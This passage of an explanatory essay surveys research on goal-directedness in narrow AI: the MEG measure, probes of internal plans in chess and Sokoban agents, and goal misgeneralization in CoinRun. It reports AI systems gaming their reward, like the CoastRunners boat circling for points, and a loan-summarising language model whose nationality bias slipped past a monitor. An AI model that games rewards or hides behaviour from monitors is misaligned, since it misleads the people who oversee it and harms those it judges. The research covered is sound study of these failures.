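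For the mouse, *n* is 2 and the best-fitting policy gives probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, so the score is 0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.5), or about 0.28 bits. MacDermott and colleagues give 0.19 for the same mouse because they use natural logarithms. Other policies in the family predict this mouse less well. One that goes to the cheese 90% of the time would score 0.21 bits, and one that goes 60% of the time would score 0.15. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 1 bit, and one that chooses at random scores 0.

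A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 1 bit, because β can be negative and the utility function then predicts its moves just as well. MacDermott and colleagues mention that anyone who dislikes this could give a minus sign to systems that do worse than chance. A mouse that always turns left, wherever the cheese is, scores 0 for the goal of getting cheese. Its moves are perfectly predictable, but knowing where the cheese is doesn't help predict them. The same mouse scores 1 bit for the goal of being on the left, so a MEG score describes a system in relation to a particular goal.

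An observer who doesn't know what the goal might be can take the highest score over a class of utility functions. For the cheese, there are really only three to try: one that gives a higher value to getting it, one that gives a higher value to missing it, and one that values both equally. With a video recommender, an observer might suspect that the system is changing its users' preferences but not know in which direction, and could search over many possible directions.

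### What the definition guarantees

MacDermott and colleagues prove that multiplying all the utilities by a number other than zero, or adding a constant to them, leaves the score unchanged. This matters because the scale of a utility function is arbitrary. If we fixed β at 1, we would predict from the cheese goal that the mouse goes to the cheese 88% of the time, and doubling the utilities would raise this to 98%. A mouse that always goes to the cheese would then look more goal-directed just because we had doubled the utilities. MEG avoids this problem by choosing the best β for each utility function.

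The score is never negative, and its maximum is the sum of log *n* over all the decisions. A reader pointed out online that the first proof that it cannot be negative was wrong, but the result is correct. The family includes uniform guessing, so its best member can't do worse than that.

A system reaches the maximum if it follows the only optimal policy for the goal, or the only worst one. A chess engine choosing among 30 legal moves could score up to log₂ 30, or about 4.9 bits, on one move. But suppose 15 of those moves preserve a draw and the other 15 lose. An engine that always preserves the draw scores only log₂(30/15) = 1 bit on that move, because half of the legal moves would have done equally well. MEG measures how much evidence the choices give that the system is pursuing the goal, and success at an easy task is weak evidence.

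A system scores 0 for any utility function it cannot affect. For example, the mouse cannot be goal-directed towards tomorrow's weather. If utility depends only on the weather, every policy has the same expected utility, and the most random policy that achieves it is uniform guessing. This excludes many goals that an observer might invent to fit a system's past behaviour.

If a system's decisions can affect a distant outcome only through certain intermediate ones, the system must be at least as goal-directed towards those intermediate outcomes (its instrumental goals) as towards the distant one. Suppose a shop's prices can affect next year's profit only through this month's takings and the number of customers who come back. A pricing algorithm that scores highly for next year's profit must then score at least as highly for some utility function of those two quantities. An observer can therefore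 look for evidence of a long-term goal in what happens this month, though this evidence alone won't show whether the algorithm's goal extends any further.

### Two small experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure in CliffWorld, a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right without falling off a cliff along the top row, while wind sometimes blows it a square closer to the edge. The agent gets 10 points at the goal, −10 on the cliff and −1 anywhere else.

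In one experiment, policies chose a random action some of the time and the best action otherwise. With random choices 10% of the time, the score for the real reward was 2.4, in natural-logarithm units summed over the whole run. At 50% it was 0.2, and at 90% it was 0.008. Across the same range, the highest score found for any utility function over the squares of the grid fell from 26.1 to 0.09. The real reward probably explains even the most competent of these policies so poorly because they are as likely to make a disastrous move as a harmless one, whereas the policies in MEG's family make serious mistakes less often than minor ones.

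The other experiment made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to as many as four. The agent followed the optimal policy each time.

| Length of goal region | Score for the real reward | Best score found for any utility function |
|---|---|---|
| 1 square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |

MacDermott and colleagues say that the score for the real reward falls as the task gets easier. This is true overall, although the score rises slightly at the last step. The scores in the final column stay high because the optimal policy heads for the nearest goal squares, so the narrower goal of reaching only those squares predicts its route better than the goal it was optimal for. With a single goal square, the score in the final column should be at least as high as the score for the real reward if the search includes that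 reward. It is lower because the search uses a neural network that may miss the best utility function, so the score it finds is only a lower bound on the true maximum.

These tests were very small and ran on a laptop. Computing MEG also requires running different policies in the environment, so a record of what a system did is not enough. MacDermott and colleagues expect that computing it may be impractical in large environments. The score also depends on which situations come up. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves differ and take them to different parts of the grid.

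### Random guessing is an easy standard to beat

MEG can give simple devices high scores. Suppose a spam filter puts 95% of spam and 95% of legitimate messages in the right folder, and the text of each message determines which folder is right. For the goal of sorting messages correctly, the filter scores 0.95 × log₂ 1.9 + 0.05 × log₂ 0.1, or about 0.71 bits per message. This is more than twice the score of the mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time, even though on most accounts the filter is much less of an agent than a mouse.

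MEG compares a goal with random guessing, not with the best explanation that doesn't mention goals. It therefore excludes Dennett's lectern, which has no options to choose from, but not the spam filter, even though we could predict the filter's behaviour at least as well from the messages in its training set as from a goal. An earlier method by the computer scientist Laurent Orseau and colleagues comes closer to Dennett's idea, because it estimates the probability that a system is a goal-directed agent rather than "just a device".

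Scores can also be misleading if the goal can refer to the system's own actions. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation then gets the maximum score for a utility function that rewards it for doing exactly what it does. A pocket calculator, for example, would be perfectly goal-directed towards displaying what it displays. MacDermott and colleagues recommend testing goals that concern the effects of a system's actions instead, and say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would not be very informative.

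### Which objections the measure survives

Rajcic and Søgaard, whose black hole example came up earlier as an argument against objective goals, also raise several objections to MEG. One concerns a grid with no cheese in it. MEG gives every behaviour in this grid a score of 0 for pursuing cheese, because no policy does better than any other. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that every strategy is then optimal, so random wandering looks the same as pursuing cheese, and the definition makes any agent goal-directed towards anything outside its influence. They reply to the score of 0 by pointing out that it is also the highest score available in that grid, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed towards the cheese. The scores are indeed equal, but a score of 0 means that none of the behaviours is goal-directed towards the cheese.

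A system can score 0 on MEG for a goal that it seems to have. If a hungry mouse thoroughly searched a grid with no cheese, we would want to say that it was looking for cheese, but MEG would give it 0 for that goal unless someone put it in a grid where it could succeed. As MacDermott and colleagues write, a lack of evidence for goal-directedness does not necessarily mean that a system lacks it.

The black hole is a slightly harder case because the mouse has a real choice between left and right, even though it ends up in the black hole either way. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the result about goals a system cannot affect may cover this case, but they think it depends on how we set up the model. The proof of that result does cover it if the utility depends only on whether the mouse ends up in the hole. All policies then have the same expected utility, so only the uniform policy remains in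 the family and the score is 0. A modeller who also gives utility for reaching the hole quickly might get a different score, but would be testing for a different goal.

Their objection about how finely to specify a goal is more serious. A tennis player may want to win the match, or to win it within a certain time. If two goals favour the same choices in every situation tested, MEG gives them the same score, so a high score can show that a goal predicts a system's behaviour well, but not that it is the only goal that does. In CliffWorld, MEG even gave a higher score to a goal other than the one that produced the policy. Further tests can rule out some of the candidates, but finer distinctions will always remain. An observer who never thinks to test the goal the system is actually pursuing will also get a misleadingly low score.

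Rajcic and Søgaard also imagine two mice that can smell the same cheese and watch each other. If they are competing, each mouse's best move depends on what it expects the other to do. A mouse that moves away from the cheese might be bluffing, or it might have a poor sense of smell. In a causal diagram, the two decisions form a loop, which MEG doesn't allow. Methods from game theory can handle such cases, but the computation they need grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

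The loop disappears if each mouse sees only the other's previous move, because all the arrows then run forward in time. If the other mouse follows a fixed policy, we can treat it as part of the environment and calculate the score as before. We could test a chess engine this way against an opponent that doesn't learn. The objection remains strong when all the agents adapt, as when several sellers use pricing algorithms that learn from one another's prices. A score measured against this month's rivals may then be of little use for predicting how the algorithm will behave next month.

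Another kind of behavioural measure separates what a system pursues from what it can do. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares an agent's performance with the best performance its abilities would allow. An agent that makes full use of its abilities scores 1, one that performs at chance level scores 0, and one that does worse gets a negative score. If the task is to stack blocks into a tower of a given height, an agent that measures the blocks inaccurately might fail and still score 1 because it did as well as its abilities allowed. Rajcic and Søgaard think that this approach could in theory deal with the black hole. But it requires someone to measure the relevant abilities first, and a score above 1 means that those measurements were wrong.

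### Looking for goals inside the system

Measuring behaviour can't distinguish between two systems that act alike for different reasons. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that examining a system's internal workings might eventually identify its goals in a way that still holds in new situations. A common method is to train a probe, a small classifier that uses numbers from inside a neural network to predict what the network represents.

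Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, train classifiers to recognise goal-directedness in general rather than any specific goal. They create policies in three ways. For some, they assign an arbitrary action to each situation. For others, they assign a random reward to every situation and find a policy that is nearly optimal for those rewards. For the rest, they put rewards in only a few situations, so that a good policy has to account for rewards further in the future. They define a policy's goal-directedness, *G*, as the probability that a more goal-directed method would produce it, divided by the probability that a less goal-directed method would. To estimate this ratio, they train a classifier on equal numbers of policies from both methods. If the classifier gives a probability *p* that a policy came from the more goal-directed method, then *G* =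 *p*/(1 − *p*), so a probability of 0.8 gives a *G* of 4.

Xu and Rivera first tried this on 10,000 artificial decision problems, each with ten situations and four actions. The most useful clue was whether a policy stayed in the same situation forever. Policies based on rewards did this less often than random ones. In a simple computer game where a taxi picks up and delivers passengers, the classifiers then learned to tell policies trained on frequent rewards from policies trained on rare ones. But when they changed 70 to 80 of the actions in trained taxi policies so that the taxi got stuck in loops, the classifiers rated the policies about as goal-directed as before. Xu and Rivera regard this as evidence that the classifiers had learned to detect something other than goal-directedness, perhaps how often a policy stays in the same place.

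They looked inside a neural network only in their last experiment. They trained copies of Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta, on mathematics problems. The loss counted every token (a word or part of a word) in the text for some copies, and only one randomly chosen token for others. A classifier could tell the two groups apart from their activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. It also correctly ranked models trained on a different set of problems by whether their loss counted one token, ten tokens or all of them.

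This shows that a training method can leave a recognisable trace in a network, but it is much weaker evidence that the trace is related to goals. The experiment relies on an analogy between a loss computed on only a few tokens and a reward that comes rarely, but a model can learn to predict a single token without planning.

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that probes for goals can work. Two networks may pursue the same goal through different internal arrangements, so a probe that recognises the goal in one may miss it in the other. A goal may also depend partly on things outside the system. For example, a mouse could learn to look for something yellow and so reliably find cheese, without representing cheese. They tested this by training up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then training probes to identify from a network's weights (the parameters that training adjusts) which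 task it had learned. The probes did no better than chance.

The philosophical points are good reasons not to expect a universal goal detector. The experiment adds less support for this view than it seems to. Both tasks involved sorting points into two groups, so the networks were classifiers, which may not have goals. The probes also used only the raw weights, and information that is hard to find there may be much easier to find in a network's activations when it runs.

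### A language model in a maze

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combined the two approaches. The researchers gave GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small language model from OpenAI, a text map showing its position, the walls and a goal square. At each step the model reasoned briefly and then moved up, down, left or right. It made ten attempts at each of 300 grids, which ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from open spaces to mazes.

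GPT-OSS-20B is a general-purpose model, but the task was narrow and the researchers knew the best moves. The share of its moves that were optimal fell from 97.3% in the smallest grids to 78.7% in the largest, and from 100% in open grids to 66.6% in full mazes. Rotating a grid, reflecting it or swapping the start and the goal made no statistically significant difference. This suggests that the model was responding to the structure of the task and not to incidental features such as which side the goal was on.

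Arghal and colleagues then added keys. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door but left the now-useless key, the model still picked it up in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards it. In another layout, two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The model collected the key 67.3% of the time, and its success rate was 71.4%, compared with 75.5% in the same grid without a key. They suggest that the model had learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games. The prompt told the model to reach the goal in as few steps as possible, so someone predicting its moves from that instruction alone would have missed some of these detours.

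To see what the model represented, they trained probes to reconstruct the map from its activations before it began to reason. The better probe identified about 70% of squares correctly and usually placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions, but it was poor at locating walls. After the model had reasoned, accuracy in recovering the map fell from 75% to 60%, while a probe's accuracy in predicting the next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%, compared with 25% for guessing. The probe predicted all of the next five moves in only 7.3% of cases, against about 0.1% for guessing.

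Arghal and colleagues also tested whether the model's mistakes made sense given its own picture of the grid, which they decoded from its activations. A driver with an outdated map may turn into a dead end while still trying to reach the destination. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right in the decoded map. Someone looking only at the model's behaviour would have seen all these moves as failures to pursue the goal.

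However, some mistakes would look optimal by chance even on an inaccurate map, since one or two of the four moves are usually optimal. The decoded map also matched the model's moves slightly less well than the real grid did. Averaged over the grid sizes, 82.5% of moves were optimal on the decoded map and 86.9% on the real grid. Arghal and colleagues think this is partly because they reduced an imprecise decoded map to a single most likely position for the model and the goal. When they allowed several possible positions, the decoded maps accounted for more of the moves, partly because more moves inevitably counted as optimal.

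It is also unclear whether the model uses what the probes found. Arghal and colleagues took activations from a run in which the model or the goal was in a different place, and copied them into the original run to see whether the next move changed. Copying them at a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts. Copying them at all layers did, but that comes close to giving the model a different map. The information may be spread across many layers, or the probes may have found something that has little effect on which move the model chooses. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence*, another 2026 paper, also proposes using interventions to distinguish systems that only appear to have goals from those that store and stabilise information about goals.

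This kind of study should be easier for most narrow systems. An engineer can usually read a robot vacuum cleaner's map without a probe, and can edit it to see whether the machine changes its route. Trained networks, such as one in a pricing algorithm, are harder to study because nobody decided in advance what their internal numbers would represent.

### Goal-directedness as a kind of predictability

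A system scores highly on MEG only if a goal predicts its choices well, so a high score guarantees that the choices are predictable in the situations tested. This is almost the opposite of the popular argument's third premise, that AI systems are hard to predict because they pursue goals of their own. For a decision with *n* options, the average uncertainty that remains once we know the system's policy and what it has observed is at most log *n* minus the score. The mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time has two options and a score of 0.28 bits, which leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty. If it always goes to the cheese, no uncertainty remains.

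Someone could still defend the premise by pointing out that an observer may not know the goal, or may not be able to work out what would achieve it. MEG assumes that the observer can do both. To calculate a chess engine's score, we would have to know how good each available move is, which a club player facing the engine doesn't know. But on this defence, the engine is hard to predict because of the observer's ignorance, rather than because of goal pursuit itself. A stronger player or a second engine would find it easier to anticipate.

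A low score also does not make a system predictable, although the last step of the popular argument requires that it does. The mouse that always turns left and the mouse that moves at random both score 0 for getting the cheese, but we can predict only the first mouse's moves.

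## What trained narrow systems turn out to pursue

"The system's goal" can mean what the designer wanted, what the training signal rewarded, or what the finished system steers towards. The distinction hardly matters for a hand-coded chess engine, because it compares positions using a rule its programmers wrote. With a trained system, the designer has to express what they want as a numerical training signal, and training then has to produce a policy from that signal. Experiments with video games show that either step can go wrong on its own.

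### A boat that collected points instead of racing

In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described the best-known case of a faulty signal. They had trained an agent by reinforcement learning to play CoastRunners, a motorboat racing game. Most players try to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect how well the agent raced, and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

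The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets just as they reappeared each time. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track. It still scored 20% higher on average than human players, and higher than it could have by completing the course normally.

Training made the agent very good at what the signal rewarded. The mistake was using points as a substitute for racing. Someone who knew the scoring rule and the positions of the targets could in principle have predicted that circling would score well. Knowing only that this was a racing game would have led them to expect the boat to finish.

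Clark and Amodei suggested letting the agent imitate human players, having people rate some of its attempts, or training it on many racing games so that it could infer that finishing usually matters. They warned that such inferences could also be wrong. For example, an agent that had played many games with a small penalty for leaving the road might treat leaving the road as unimportant where it was dangerous.

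### The coin at the end of the level

A system trained on a correct reward signal does not necessarily pursue what the signal rewards. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a simple game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The designers wanted the agent to get the coin, and they rewarded only that, with 10 points.

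In training, the coin always lay at the far right of the level, next to a wall, and touching it ended the attempt. The agent practised on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million time steps and learned to reach the end reliably. The researchers then put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. The agent generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

It is hard to count how often this happens, because an agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. They also tested a crude program that only ever moved right, choosing at random whether to jump, and it got the coin in 55.50% of levels. The trained agent could have reached its score by going for the coin, always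 successfully, in only about 8% of levels and behaving like the crude program in the rest. Even 8% may be an overestimate, since Armstrong and colleagues think the agent's small advantage could come entirely from avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends.

Langosco and colleagues similarly compared their agent with a policy that could not see the coin. The agent missed the coin less often than that policy would have, so the coin may have had some influence on it.

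This happened because "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" earned the same reward in every training level. Langosco and colleagues expect training to produce a substitute goal when that goal is easier to learn than the intended one or offers more frequent signs of progress. They compare this with evolution, which selected for having descendants but produced people who care more about food and love.

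The agent became much better at going for the coin when the researchers placed it at random in just 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a separate replication, in which agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level could later find it anywhere. Armstrong and colleagues instead used images from the new levels, without any rewards, to produce two candidate goals that fitted the training data, getting the coin and reaching the right. A person chose between them, and after further training the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels.

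### A wrong goal, a lost skill or a habit

Systems often fail in unfamiliar situations because they stop doing anything sensible. Langosco and colleagues call this a failure of capability. They distinguish it from goal misgeneralization, in which a system keeps its skills but appears to use them for something other than what its training rewarded. The CoinRun agent still jumped over obstacles and dodged enemies in levels it had never seen. Since it kept the skills needed to reach the coin, Langosco and colleagues describe it as having the wrong goal.

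To make the distinction precise, they used Laurent Orseau's method, which compares how well a path is explained by an agent heading for a destination and by a "device" following a fixed table of reactions. A system has misgeneralized its goal if it earns little reward and its paths still fit the agent explanation better. They tested this on paths they built by hand in a 20 by 20 grid. The method gave a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent to paths that led efficiently to the goal's former location, and 0.07 to paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route.

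This confirms that the definition separates the two kinds of failure, but it doesn't settle the case of CoinRun. A device in this test reacts only to what is directly in front of it, and "go right whatever you see" counts as a device. The CoinRun agent may have learned a habit of moving right and jumping when something is in the way, without any destination.

Researchers who study deception face the same choice. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) contrasts an opossum that plays dead by instinct with a poker player who bluffs because of what the opponent will then believe. Telling the two apart requires changing the circumstances and seeing whether the behaviour still fits its supposed purpose. For example, a dog that wants to play may whine at the door, apparently to make its owner think it needs the toilet. If it keeps whining when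 the owner plainly doesn't believe it, it has probably just learned that whining opens doors. Smith and colleagues also discuss a language model that learned, while summarising loan applications, to describe applicants of certain nationalities more critically in a way that a monitor missed. They guess that this was a reflex rather than a plan because the training was so narrow, though they say only further investigation could settle the matter. Their reasoning is grounds for taking seriously the possibility that narrow systems in general act from habit.

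In one CoinRun test, the researchers made the wall at the end of the level permeable. An agent heading for the end of the level should have stopped there, but this one went through the wall and kept moving right all 114 times it got that far. In the replication by Armstrong and colleagues, an agent reached a solid wall and kept jumping against it while the coin lay in view behind the agent. Both results fit a habit of moving right better than the goal of reaching the end. They are also compatible with the goal of being as far right as possible, which predicts almost the same behaviour. A better test would use a level where the only way to the right starts with a long detour to the left.

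Mazes provide stronger evidence of a goal, because no single direction is right at every junction. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent still navigated to the corner through mazes it had not seen before. In another version, they trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a random place, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those where the red line lay on the way. The training had never required a choice between colour and shape. The objects were in random places, so a habit of moving in some direction cannot explain this result. Even if we call it a habit of approaching yellow things, it leads the agent through a new maze to a particular object, so it differs very little from a goal in Dung's minimal sense.

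In another game, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so it made sense to pick up every key. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen that showed how many it was carrying. The agent had come to pursue the keys themselves, though they were useful only for opening chests. The language model that fetched useless keys in text mazes made a similar mistake.

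Looking inside the CoinRun agent made its goal harder to identify, because its two components had learned different substitutes for the coin. The actor chooses actions, while the critic estimates future reward and guides the actor's training. The critic gave its highest estimates when the character stood next to the end wall, and the presence of the coin made no discernible difference. But the actor went straight through the wall when it could, so the critic's estimates would not have revealed where the actor was going.

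### Future moves inside a chess network

Several explanations can fit the way a system plays, so researchers have also looked for plans inside trained networks. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies Leela Chess Zero, the strongest neural chess engine. The full engine searches through possible continuations, but the paper examines only the network that suggests moves. This network takes one position and gives every legal move a probability. On its own it reaches a rating above 2600 on Lichess. Nobody programmed it to look ahead, and it might have got this strong by recognising patterns, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once.

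The researchers chose about 22,500 puzzles that had a single winning line and that Leela's network solved but a weaker network did not. In one, White moves a knight to a square where a pawn has to capture it, then checkmates with a rook. The rook move is the third, counting both sides' moves. If the network looks ahead, it should represent the rook move before it chooses the knight move.

Researchers trained a probe to identify the third move from the network's activations on the starting position alone. The probe was right up to 92% of the time. A similar probe on a network with random parameters was right only 15% of the time, so the probe was not working out the move by itself.

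A network can contain information without using it, so the researchers also altered Leela's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a position. Leela keeps a separate set of these for each of the 64 squares. The researchers made a small change to a position, such as removing a piece, and copied the resulting activations for one square into the network while it processed the original position. When they did this in a middle layer for the square where the third move would land, the log odds of the correct first move fell by an average of 1.88, enough to take a probability of 50% down to 13%. The most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the first move's destination and the square changed in the position, produced an average fall of only 0.55, enough to take 50% down to about 37%.

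They also found a connection, set by a single number, that carries information from the third move's square back to the first's. Setting that number to zero took the probability of the correct move from, say, 50% to below 18% in more than a tenth of the puzzles. Setting the other 4,095 numbers in the same part of the network to zero had much less effect. When they instead stopped the network from working out what the piece could do after the third move, the probability fell by at least this much in 60% of the puzzles they tested.

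This is good evidence that the network uses future moves in difficult tactical positions. It doesn't show that the network looks ahead in quiet positions, or that it compares different lines as a conventional engine does. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, examined the second question with 609 puzzles that had two roughly equally good first moves. Disrupting the squares in one line made the network more likely to choose the other, often even when the square belonged to the line's third move. Cruz also found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, though the seventh was close to the limit. He could not determine whether this was true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

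A later study, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025), found that the network can work out a winning line and then play something else. For each of the network's 15 layers, the researchers read off the move it would have chosen if it had stopped there. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer preferred the winning move but the final output did not. The network showed the usual signs of look-ahead on these puzzles too. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of them, and the network played a quiet move instead in 68.3%.

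The last layers favoured keeping the king safe and reducing the opponent's threats. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the activations so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. On a broader set of 10,000 puzzles, the adjusted network solved 519 more but failed 129 that it had previously solved, so the caution is sometimes useful.

The network preferred safe moves even though its training signal was sound. Training had rewarded it for matching the moves that the full engine's search examined most. When the researchers ran that search on the puzzles, an average of 93.1% of its effort went to the winning move, so the signal would have favoured the sacrifice if these positions had come up in training, which they probably had not. As with CoinRun, the network had learned something that worked in training and applied it where it no longer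 worked. Another part of the network, which estimates the chances of winning, rated the sacrifice above the chosen move in 97% of cases. The full engine usually recovers the winning move if it has enough time to search.

### Plans inside a Sokoban player

The Leela network learned from the results of a search, but researchers found planning in a Sokoban agent that had learned only from reward. In this puzzle game, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player cannot pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to solve.

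In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. Their agent had no built-in model of the game, but it had a memory laid out like the board, which it updated several times before each move.

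Researchers trained probes to read two things from an agent's memory of each square: the direction from which the player would next step onto it, and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. The probes did far better than similar ones that saw only the board. Their predictions, drawn as arrows, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and sometimes changed when a wall blocked the way. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the routes became better predictions of what it later did.

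To test whether these routes guided the agent, Bush and colleagues designed levels that had a short route and a long one. The agent normally took the short route. They then altered its memory, marking the short route as one it would never use and adding an arrow at the start of the long route. An alteration counted as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made the same alterations with random patterns of similar size.

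| Layer altered | Player took the long route | With random patterns | Box took the long route | With random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results for random patterns varied widely, but the real alterations did much better on average in every layer. They also seem to have changed the whole plan, not just the next move, since the routes the probes decoded afterwards went the long way round. The plans appeared during training at about the time the agent began to benefit from extra computing time. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a simplified Pac-Man, but they leave open whether agents of other designs learn to plan in less orderly environments. The agent's memory is shaped like the board, which probably makes such plans easier to learn and to find.

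Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism in an agent of the same design. They found 59 sets of numbers, each laid out like the board, that hold the planned routes. When they stopped these sets from carrying information from one move to the next, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 sets. Some of the network's parameters encode where a push would take a box, and the network uses them to extend a route one square at a time. If a route runs into a wall, negative values spread back along it and erase it. The researchers strengthened the parameters that extend routes, and an agent trained on 10 by 10 boards was then able to solve a 40 by 40 board.

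Taufeeque and colleagues also compared what the agent had learned with what its training rewarded. The reward was +10 for finishing a level, +1 for putting a box on a target, −1 for removing one and −0.1 for every step. If two routes finish the same level in 20 and 30 steps, the longer one earns 1 point less. But the values that the agent attaches to its routes don't depend on length. It usually picks the shorter route because routes grow at a limited speed, so the shorter one normally connects a box to a target first. This difference between the reward and how the agent chooses is harmless and almost invisible in ordinary levels, but knowing about it allowed the researchers to get the agent to take the longer of two routes.

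The Sokoban researchers conclude that their agent is a "mesa-optimizer", a trained system that has learned to pursue goals by internal reasoning. This is a stronger claim than Langosco and colleagues make about CoinRun, where the agent's behaviour revealed a wrong goal but nobody had found a planning process behind it. The Sokoban agent does have a planning process, and its goal is almost the one its designers intended.

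### What the accounts of goals make of these systems

On the behavioural account, all these game players have goals, but often not the ones we would expect from their designers' aims or their training signals. Assuming that the CoinRun agent's goal is to get coins predicts its moves well in training but badly afterwards, whereas assuming that its goal is to move right predicts them well in both cases. This account therefore lets us conclude that the agent learned the wrong goal without making any claim about its mechanism, but it doesn't let us distinguish a goal of being on the right from a sufficiently flexible habit of going there.

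Butlin's historical account instead gives the same agent the goal of getting the coin, because its learning served to promote the reward for the coin. On this view, an agent that runs past the coin seems to be failing at its own goal rather than succeeding at another. That may be a reasonable way to judge the agent's performance, but it is a poor way to predict where the agent will go next.

The Sokoban agent comes closest to meeting the strict internal condition, which requires a system to represent the value of outcomes separately from what leads to them. The agent represents where pushes will take a box. Targets add positive value to possible routes, obstacles add negative value, and changing the represented routes changes what the agent does. But the same numbers encode both a route and its value, so the two are not fully separate. These studies also did not include an outcome devaluation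 experiment, which would test whether the agent changes its plans when solving the puzzle stops being worthwhile.

The chess network meets half of the condition because it represents where a line leads. It is less clear that it chooses moves because it values winning. In the puzzles where it played too safely, the move it chose often disagreed with its own estimate of the winning chances. Reducing its sensitivity to threats changed its moves, much as editing a hand-coded engine's scoring rule would. But the researchers had to measure that sensitivity using another engine's definition of a threat.

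### Systems trained on right answers

Jenner and colleagues note that this version of Leela was trained by supervised learning on records of searches by an earlier version. On Butlin's account, it therefore has no goal, like the engine that learned to copy another engine's moves. It still looks ahead, so scoring each output separately evidently doesn't prevent a network from learning to represent later moves, at least when the right answers come from a search that included them.

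A spam filter's labels don't depend on later messages, so representing the future would not help it match them, and the chess results give no reason to expect it to contain a plan. The results leave open whether systems between these extremes do, such as a pricing system trained to copy the decisions of experienced managers, who were thinking about next month's customers when they set today's prices.

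It is also harder to tell what a supervised system was pursuing when it made a mistake. Langosco and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning allows a fairly clear separation between skill (knowing how the environment responds) and the goal, which corresponds to the reward. The CoinRun agent's skill was evident because it got past the monsters on its way to the wrong place. A filter's mistakes provide no comparable evidence that its skill is intact. Suppose that all the fraudulent messages in its training data mentioned an invoice, and that it now sends a plumber's genuine invoice to the junk folder. We could say that it competently pursues the wrong target, or that it never learned to recognise fraud. Under either description, we would expect it to send the next genuine invoice to the junk folder too.

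## Whether a narrow system has interests or purposes of its own

The popular argument starts from the premise that narrow AI systems have no self-interest. In the weak sense, self-interest means only acting to keep oneself running or in control, which a machine could do even if nothing were good or bad for it. In the strong sense, it means acting for one's own good, which is possible only for something that can be better or worse off. The premise therefore depends partly on whether anything can be good or bad for a chess engine or a robot vacuum cleaner.

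### Taking an interest and having one

People take an interest in what they care about, but something can also be in their interest because it is good for them, whether or not they care about it. Quitting smoking is in a smoker's interest even if the smoker doesn't want to quit. Basl (2014) uses this distinction in *Machines as Moral Patients We Shouldn't Care About (Yet)* to ask whether a machine without a mind could have interests.

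A maple tree presumably doesn't care about anything, but acid is still bad for it, and sunlight and water are good for it. We talk about cars in a similar way: fresh oil is good for a car, and constant hard braking is bad for it, even though the brakes are there to stop the car. This may be shorthand for what is good or bad for the owner, who will have to pay for new brakes. Some philosophers say the same about the maple, arguing that acid is bad for it only because people like maples to grow.

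Calling something bad for a plant doesn't always mean that it is bad for people. As Basl points out, weed killer is useful to gardeners because it is bad for weeds, so "bad for weeds" can't mean "bad for gardeners". Such cases are harder to find for cars, because whatever ruins a car usually also harms someone who owns or uses it.

### From functions to interests

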